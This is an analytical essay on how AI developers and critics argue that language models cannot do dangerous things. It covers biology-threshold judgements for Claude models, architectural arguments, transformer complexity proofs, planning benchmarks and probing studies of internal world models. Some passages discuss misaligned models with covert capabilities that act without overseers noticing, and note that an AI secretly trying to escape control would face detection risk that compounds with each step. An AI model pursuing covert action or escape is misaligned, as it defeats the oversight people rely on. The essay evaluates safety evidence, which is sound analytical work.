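Stein-Perlman agrees with Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous, but thinks Meta's tests could not support it. Roughly the same criticism applies to the whole group. The companies published their test scores and their claims of safety, but left out most of what the template puts between them.

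One reader replied that high scores might be compatible with safety because the tests, unlike real work, did not require long memory or learning on the job. This may well be right, but a company that takes this view can no longer use the tests to rule out the capability and needs other evidence that the model lacks it.

### When a developer cannot rule it out

In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with biological weapons to require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards under its policy. It released the model with those safeguards without having established that they were needed. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published at their release, describes many biology tests. In uplift trials, people planned the acquisition of a bioweapon with and without the model's help. Experts also probed the model, and it attempted long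 virology tasks, questions about virology images, and the design of DNA that would get past screening by companies that make it to order.

OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could research a question, operate a web browser and run code. The company announced in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

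These decisions still required developers to judge how much doubt was too much, but the consequences of an error had changed. A company that wrongly rules out a capability may release a dangerous model with weak protection, whereas one that wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous mostly inconveniences biologists whose questions the model refuses. However, the company's argument now depends on whether the safeguards work, and it still relies partly on inability claims. The AI Security Institute points out that an argument from safeguards against misuse still has to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

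### Anthropic's biology judgements in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy placed less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Thresholds did not disappear, though. The two for chemical and biological weapons appear in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1:

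- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential, and to use them.
- **CB-2:** the model can functionally substitute for the scarce experts whose skills are currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind.

Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, without claiming to be certain that they do. Its remaining inability claim is that these models lack CB-2 capabilities.

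The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the definition of CB-2 in *Claude Opus 4.8*, pointing out that the threshold had earlier covered significant help to threat actors in general. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification in its system card, but Mowshowitz considered it a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. He also objected that it presumes a shortage of world-class specialists is the only obstacle that counts. This builds a necessity premise into the definition. If a team could develop a novel weapon without such a specialist, a model could help it greatly and still not meet the CB-2 threshold.

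In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the threshold's old wording, as Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic would have come close to conceding that the model had crossed.

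Mythos 5.1 came next, and Anthropic described its evidence at length. Most of the automated test results made it harder to rule capabilities out. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks relevant to CB-1, and Anthropic considered any score above 0.80 notable. On questions about virology images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. It did poorly only at designing DNA to evade screening, where it met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic had come to doubt that this test measured anything biologically meaningful.

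Two further tests concerned CB-2. In the first, Mythos 5.1 studied RNA sequences with measured scores, predicted the scores of other sequences, and designed new ones to score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and Anthropic concluded that the model matched the best of them. In the second, the model predicted which altered virus shells would assemble properly. It beat a program trained on protein sequences, without using specialised software.

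Anthropic says both skills are necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous work. If the model had failed, its failures would have been good evidence against CB-2. Because it passed, the decision depended on people's assessments of the model.

A panel of experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. This spread among so few people suggests that the rating depends heavily on who asks the questions.

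Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, also ran an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. The pathologists' teams did slightly better on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the pathologists' teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, which counts against a claim that the model cannot stand in for specialists. But the teams only produced written plans, and the pathologists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

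Anthropic's case for "not CB-2" rests on weaknesses that reviewers saw repeatedly. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and tended to arrive at the same design regardless of the prompt. It made overoptimistic plans and reassured users about obstacles until they challenged it. Some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses, and some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users with expertise were more likely to catch the errors, while others continued without correcting them.

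This is better evidence of inability than a low score would be, because it shows what goes wrong and why a less expert team could not easily fix it. Better prompting and harnesses reduced the problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort. However, the exercise may have understated Mythos 5.1's abilities, because the red team mostly used an earlier version from which Anthropic had removed the safety training, and Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat worse in these respects than the finished model.

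Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September, relies on these findings. Anthropic reran its evaluations and found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on "several of the weaknesses" that had disqualified the earlier model from CB-2. This comparison is sounder than the one Anthropic made in 2025 between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, because Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold. But any mistake in that judgement carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.5. A series of modest improvements can also add up to a large one, and "several" does not specify how many weaknesses had shrunk.

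External evaluators checked only some of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among them. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and focused on whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It did not aim to verify that the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

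Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. If "not CB-2" were false, the public would rely on Fable's safeguards and on Anthropic's vetting of the organisations that use Mythos.

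*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the biology results from the system card. Teams again had 16 hours, this time for one task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

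Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but had doubts about the method. He described the company's assessments as gathering data and then going by "vibes", and he wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures and that their capabilities will then jump suddenly. He was not convinced that the assessments would catch such a jump in advance, though he thought it unlikely that the small improvement in Mythos 5.2 was one.

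### What would change the answer

Stein-Perlman had asked companies to report their results, explain how they interpreted them, and say what would change their minds. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was doing much of this. The Mythos 5.1 card gives benchmarks for the automated tests, describes the scale the experts used, compares the model with people on several tasks, and lists the weaknesses on which the conclusion depends. Anthropic also gave the model eight attempts at each CB-2 test, which partly addresses the complaint about poor testing.

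The last request is still largely unmet. Mythos 5.1 reached notable benchmarks on both CB-2 tests, and Anthropic still judged that it was not CB-2. That is defensible if the tests measure only skills that are necessary but not sufficient. But nobody outside the company can tell how novel a model's ideas would have to be, or how few errors it would have to make, before Anthropic stopped treating "poor strategic judgment" as disqualifying. Anthropic has reduced the problem by giving Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biology safeguards than earlier models, although it had judged that neither was CB-2.

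Other developers have sometimes disclosed less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentioned tests without giving the results, and found a few such omissions in Anthropic's much longer document. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's system card for that model, Mowshowitz thought the model was unlikely to pose big new risks, apart from a small added risk because it uses computers better. This judgement is also about how much risk a model adds compared with its predecessors, so it is only as reassuring as the case that those predecessors were safe.

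Developers also make inability claims about loss of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misaligned models, those whose aims conflict with people's, as a series of numbered claims, much like a safety case. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without their overseers noticing. The later claims concern how the models behave and how well the company could limit any damage, so the argument does not rest on inability alone. Anthropic lists two limitations of this argument: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and they could change suddenly as models grow.

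The AI Security Institute's warning about results near a threshold applies most directly to Anthropic's claim about automated research. In its September system cards, Anthropic said its models had not crossed the automated research threshold because they were far from able to replace its researchers and it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In its August risk report, it had already said it was less confident than before, partly because the most concrete tests had saturated. A few days before Mowshowitz's November review, METR estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed with that decision.

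## Arguments from how language models are built

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models before saying what the models could not do. Some critics think that testing is unnecessary, because how developers train or design a language model is enough to establish what it cannot do. If such an argument worked, it would provide stronger support than any number of tests that a model failed, because it would also apply to prompts nobody has tried and models nobody has built. It would therefore support the persistence premise as well as the absence premise.

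### Text without meaning

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. The training text contains plenty of E but nothing from I, so a model has no evidence about which goes with which.

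In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B used to say things like "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply and A is satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help her.

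Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, and its output included advice to place the sticks over one's head. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

GPT-4 could do sums like that, as Alexander pointed out to Pinker. Bender and Koller can answer that GPT-4 was not a pure language model, because OpenAI had also trained it on human judgements. They said from the start that their argument did not apply to systems whose training includes more than form, such as photographs paired with text. They also conceded that public computer code contains some evidence of meaning, because programmers' tests list inputs with the expected outputs. But this answer means that their argument does not apply to most of today's products. Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical that these systems understand much, notes in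 The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that the extra training makes ChatGPT and its rivals more than language models.

Using the octopus in a safety argument, which Bender and Koller did not do, raises a further difficulty. They considered translation programs trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translations to learn from. If these became as accurate as other programs, they wrote, it might turn out that accurate translation does not require understanding. One can say the same about any task a model masters, and the octopus itself deceived A for quite a while before the bear appeared. One can then keep the premise that models lack understanding whatever they achieve, but can no longer infer from it what they will be unable to do.

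LeCun makes a related argument about the amount of information in text. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone. He concludes that language models miss most of how the physical world works, and points to the lack of domestic robots. His argument may hold for robots, but it doesn't rule out cyberattacks or fraudulent emails, because these are sequences of symbols, which he accepts that language models handle well.

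### Errors that compound

LeCun also argues that language models are unreliable because they write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about one chance in 23,000. Better training can reduce e, and at e = 0.001 an answer of the same length would be right 37 per cent of the time. But unless e is zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. LeCun was still calling these models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

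The algebra is correct, but it assumes that e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from one (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (noted in Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

The assumption about recovery matters most. Miranda suggests an alternative in which the model moves between being on course and off course. If it goes off with probability e at each step and gets back with probability r, then in the long run it is on course a fraction

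r / (r + e)

of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 91 per cent, whether the answer has a thousand tokens or a million. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to fit to real data. It is at least plausible, because models that reason in writing before they answer often reach a wrong result, notice it and correct it. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* made this point against the claim that error can only grow.

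Fairly simple checks also remove much of the problem of compounding errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on what AI systems provably cannot do, finds LeCun's kind of formula accurate to within 5 per cent for a plain chain of reasoning, so errors do compound when nobody checks them. With two redundant checks, though, the bound on the chain's error rate depends on e² instead of e. In the thesis's running example, the error rate with these checks would have been 3.2 per cent if errors were independent, and it was 4.7 per cent in actual use.

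*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows that LeCun's formula is a poor guide to what current models can do. GPT-5 attempted 45 puzzles about running a lift, in which a single illegal move invalidates the whole plan. It solved 35, and one of its plans had 1,729 steps. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of completing that plan without an error would be about one in 35 million. Either GPT-5's error rate was tiny or it fixed its mistakes while reasoning, and in both cases the formula gives the wrong answer with a realistic-looking e.

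The formula is more accurate when mistakes are irreversible. An AI secretly trying to escape human control could not undo being noticed, so even a small chance of detection at each step would add up. The formula fits ordinary hacking less well, because a hacker can fail nine times and still get in on the tenth attempt.

### Knowing what is true

Walid Saba, an AI researcher, tried to prove that language models can never be harmful on their own. His column for the website of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, is addressed to an imaginary Aunt Edna who has been watching too much news. The argument of Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, goes roughly as follows:

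1. To cause harm, a system must devise a plan to achieve a harmful goal.
2. The plan has subgoals g₁, g₂, …, gₙ.
3. Before it moves on to g₂, the system has to know that it has accomplished g₁.
4. To know that, it must know what is now true that was not true before.
5. A language model cannot decide what is true.

Therefore a language model cannot cause harm.

These steps don't depend on the goal being harmful. If we replace "cause harm" with "fix a bug in a program", the argument also implies that a language model could never fix a bug. But coding agents fix bugs every day. They change the code, run the tests, check whether they passed, and then move on to the next step or try again.

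Saba uses "know" to mean a mental state of belief that the system can reflect on, and he has some grounds for saying that language models lack this. But carrying out a plan requires much less. A washing machine starts to wash when a sensor registers that the drum is full, and nobody thinks it has beliefs about water. An agent only needs a signal that is usually right about whether the last step worked, and computers supply such signals constantly.

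Saba makes a stronger point when he says that models take in text without being able to tell which parts of it are true. That explains some of their factual errors, but it doesn't stop a model from reading an error message. He also excludes harm that people do with a tool, such as a rock or a knife, so even a sound version of his argument would not cover a criminal using a model.

### No lasting state

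Another argument starts from the fact that a language model is a fixed function, whose parameters do not change when people use it. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* states that any concepts or strategies so exist only within one evaluation of the function and "are cleared at each step". Someone might conclude that a system which forgets everything after each token can't have a lasting goal, and therefore can't carry out a long scheme.

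The text remains, however, and the model processes it again at every step, including any goal written there. Similarly, a night nurse who has never met a patient can continue the treatment from the chart. The model also uses the same parameters at each step, so a tendency that training put into them will recur without having to be carried over from the previous step.

Agents give a language model a memory that can outlast the conversation. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple agent built to do long arithmetic. Its memory holds an expression. The language model chooses which operation to do next, a tool fetches the two numbers, the model calculates the result, and another tool writes it back in place of the operation. This repeats until one number remains. The tools do no arithmetic and give no hints.

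Qiao and colleagues compared this agent with the same models answering in one go, on 1,300 expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. On short expressions the agent had no consistent advantage, because a mistake in any step made the final answer wrong. At 30 operations it led by 18 to 35 percentage points on the three models they tested. Although each call to the model was brief and separate, the system as a whole completed long calculations.

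The lack of internal memory does support a weaker conclusion. If an agent's only lasting record is text, its overseers can read and delete it. This is a reason to keep agents' memories readable, but it concerns how much control overseers have rather than what agents are unable to do.

### What transformers provably cannot do

Researchers have proved some limits on transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but when each step of a calculation needs the previous step's result, the number of layers limits how many steps the transformer can do.

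In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this precise using threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a fixed number. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows at most polynomially. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer working in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

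They then listed problems that such a transformer cannot solve perfectly, including systems of linear equations and AI planning. Most of these results assume standard conjectures about complexity. The researchers also gave three caveats. The limit applies only to large enough inputs, so a transformer may do small cases easily. It concerns only exact solutions, and it no longer holds once the model reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does when it writes.

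In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much difference this makes. Each token that the model writes can serve as memory for the next pass. If TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can solve in about t(n) steps on an input of length n, and CoT(t(n)) is what some transformer can solve by writing t(n) intermediate tokens, then

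TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

So t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a computer. The power of the system depends on how many it may write:

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, within what a computer can do with logarithmic memory |
| About n | Enough to imitate any finite-state machine |
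| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results assume a slightly idealised transformer. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take far too much computation. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports experiments in which small transformers learned a rule that no interpolation between their training examples could have produced. This refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate, but the evidence comes from two-layer networks on artificial tasks and does not show how well a large model generalises.

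Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even when it writes out its steps. This is partly because its codes for the positions of tokens eventually repeat. Unlimited precision doesn't entirely solve the problem, since the influence of any one token on the output shrinks towards zero as the input grows. But they also prove that an agent made from the same kind of finite-precision transformers, a memory and a few simple tools can imitate any Turing machine.

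An impossibility proof therefore applies to the system its assumptions describe, and it can support a safety argument only if people will run that system. The proof might apply to a filter that reads a message and returns one label in a single pass, but it would not apply to an agent that writes notes and runs programs.

News coverage can easily omit this qualification. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue from the computational complexity of running a language model that it cannot carry out or check tasks beyond a certain complexity, and they extend this argument to agents. Landymore's article on the paper for Futurism was headlined *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. But an agent can hand a hard calculation to an ordinary program that runs outside the model, and the limit on the model's own computation does not apply to that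 program.

### The record of "cannot plan"

The claim that language models cannot plan is a good test of arguments from how models are built, because researchers have measured planning ability for years. The claim also matters for safety because, according to The Decoder, LeCun dismisses doomsday scenarios partly on that basis.

In classical planning, a task consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions, each with conditions that must hold before it is taken and effects that follow. In Blocksworld, the standard example, the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A program can check the finished plan, so nobody has to judge whether it sounds reasonable.

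Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on planning problems in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, and on average only about 12 per cent of its plans worked. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, about 34 per cent worked. Asking it to reason step by step barely helped, and fine-tuning the older GPT-3 on a thousand examples raised that model's success rate to only 20 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, most of the 50 people who tried Blocksworld solved it.

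The researchers then renamed the actions and objects in the problems, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. GPT-4's score fell to 4 per cent with misleading names and 2 per cent with random ones. According to *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark built from these tests, this suggested that GPT-4 had been matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. But GPT-4's plans improved when Valmeekam and colleagues had a checking program point out the errors and let it try again, so "cannot plan" described the model working alone better than the model with a checker.

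In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within a week in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. It solved 97.8 per cent of the Blocksworld problems, where the best earlier model had solved 62.6 per cent, and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, where no earlier model had reached 5 per cent. But it solved only 23.6 per cent of problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it usually produced a plan even when the researchers had made the goal impossible. They suspected that a cap on its reasoning was lowering its scores, and critics later made the same complaint about Apple's puzzle tests.

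The title of their paper keeps the old claim by calling o1 a "large reasoning model" instead of a large language model. They used the new name because OpenAI had trained o1 differently and they thought it worked differently. But a safety argument cannot rely on such a change of name. If "language models cannot plan" was meant to reassure people about the systems companies would go on to build, the claim had to cover o1 as well.

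The following summer, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with a conventional planner and found that even the best did not plan robustly. Corrêa and colleagues then set a much harder test of 360 new tasks in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools. The planner Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had half an hour per task.

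| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped it on those. On the four it never recognised, it lost only seven tasks in total. Corrêa and colleagues think it is becoming settled that language models can plan.

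GPT-4.1's score shows that the old claim had some basis. OpenAI released the model in 2025 without o1's kind of reasoning training, and it planned very badly. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's results that planning is too hard for a transformer in one pass and that writing out steps extends what it can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

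Narrower claims remain defensible. Conventional planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan, and they use a tiny fraction of the computing power. They also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro easily in some domains, such as coordinating planetary rovers, where it solved 16 of 45 tasks and the best planner solved 34. Formal puzzles also differ from real situations because all their rules are given in advance. This difference could matter a great deal for long schemes against people who fight back. But someone who wants to do harm needs only a plan that works, even if it is longer than necessary and takes more computing power to find.

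## Evidence from inside the model on whether it represents the world

LeCun claims that language models have no world model. Puzzle scores test this only indirectly, because a model might solve a puzzle without representing the situation it describes, or represent the situation and still fail. Researchers have therefore examined the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. They train probes to find out what information the activations contain, and change the activations to find out which of that information the model uses.

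### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model that reads the moves of a board game keeps track of the board. They run the model on many games and save its activations after each move as a list of numbers, x. They know the true position, so they can label each list with what was on a particular square: a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Then they train a small classifier to predict the label from the list. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

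p = softmax(Wx)

Here W is a table of weights that gives one weighted sum for each possible answer, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts W but not the model. The researchers then score the probe on games it was not trained on.

A high probe score alone proves little. A flexible enough probe may have learned to compute the position itself. The answer may also be easy to read from the input, so that any network that passed its input along would score well. Or the probe may detect information that the model contains but never uses.

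### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves determines the state of the board, but working it out takes some effort because a disc can change colour many times.

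Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The training data didn't include the rules or state which squares were next to each other. The model learned to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play, and afterwards its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that began with one particular opening move (a quarter of all possible games), still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on games that weren't in its training data.

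Li and colleagues then probed for the board. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent they got wrong on an untrained network. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. A slightly more complex probe, a two-layer neural network, got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer of the trained network. It still got about 25 per cent wrong on the untrained network, so the low error rate was not simply the result of the more complex probe computing the board itself.

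To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they stopped it partway through its calculation and adjusted its activations until the probe read one square differently, say black instead of white:

x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The list of moves stayed the same. If the network used its internal board to predict moves, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. The researchers counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. The network could not have memorised anything about positions that no legal game can reach, and on 1,000 of these the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

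Othello-GPT was trained only on form, in Bender and Koller's sense, yet it came to represent the board that the move sequences described. This refutes the idea that a network trained only to predict sequences can learn only surface statistics. But Othello is a favourable case, because the moves determine the board exactly, whereas text leaves out most of the world it describes.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model did represent the board linearly. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This change alone raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

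The first linear probes failed because the players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover the disc's colour from this relative code, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and neither fact helps without the other. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot combine them in this way. The information was in the model, but in a code those probes could not read. Nanda and colleagues saw this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

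The new encoding also simplified the intervention. Adding a single vector in the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The older, more laborious method did about as well. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Later studies extended the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained small transformers on pairs of games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could alter the network's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as a probe trained on that game, which suggests that the network used one representation for both games.

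Othello-GPT does not rely only on its internal representation of the board, though. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Cruder rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation still changed the model's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both. These experiments do not show whether its predictions are as consistent with one another as they would be if they all came from one board. Behavioural tests address that question, and one of them also uses Othello.

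### What the input gives away

The untrained network was a rough check on how much of a probe's score came from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more exact one. Let T be the quantity that the probe predicts, O a simple description of the input, and I the whole input. The floor is the best score that anyone could get from O, and the ceiling is the best score from I. For a numerical quantity, the floor is the share of T's variation that O accounts for:

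floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The ceiling has the same formula with I in place of O. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the probe's result is the fraction of the headroom that it recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If U is 1, the probe recovers everything that can be known from the input. If U is 0, it does no better than the simple description, and if U is negative, it does worse.

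For Othello, Garg built a floor from a description that includes which player placed each disc and when, but never works out which discs changed colour. It predicts 80 per cent of the squares correctly. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, so

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

A method that uses only a record of who placed each disc scores 0.81 when the labels are "mine" and "yours". A linear probe scored 0.986, closing 92 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

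The result depends on which description sets the floor. If the description gives only the square's position and the move number, the floor is 0.62, and the same black-and-white probe recovers 33 per cent of the headroom instead of falling below the floor. The richer description is the better test here, because tracking changes of colour is the hard part of knowing the board. However, the −0.30 understates the probe's performance a little, because Garg computed the floor with a more flexible predictor than the linear probe. With a linear predictor for both, U is about −0.07, so the probe is roughly at the floor.

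Garg applied the same method to well-known claims about language models. Nobody can calculate the true ceiling for these claims, so Garg set it to 1, which if anything makes the probes look worse. A better text-based predictor might raise the floors, which would also lower U, so the percentages are approximate. The scores for places are R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains, and the other scores are accuracy.

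| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe's score | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello squares, as black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares, as mine or yours | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Places worldwide (largest model) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places in New York City (largest model) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Truth, on a new subject | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | Too little headroom to tell |

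### Places, truth and users

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's open-weight Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that the probe could produce a map even if the model recorded only which country a place was in, because the probe could learn where each country was and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe then tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. They took this as weak evidence that the model represents location and that the probe had memorised how to convert the model's coordinates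 into human ones.

Garg tested how well the answers could be predicted from spelling alone, using groups of two to four characters from each name. Spelling predicted a good deal, partly because some of the inputs contained the answer, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still recovered 63 to 77 per cent of the headroom for places worldwide and in the United States, so this claim largely held up.

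The results for New York City don't establish that language models form detailed maps of individual cities. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might eventually do so, since the largest model did best there. But many of the place names include a borough or a number, and spelling alone gave an R² of 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37. The smallest model scored 0.22 and the largest 0.36. The largest model may have a map of the city, or it may just make better use of the names.

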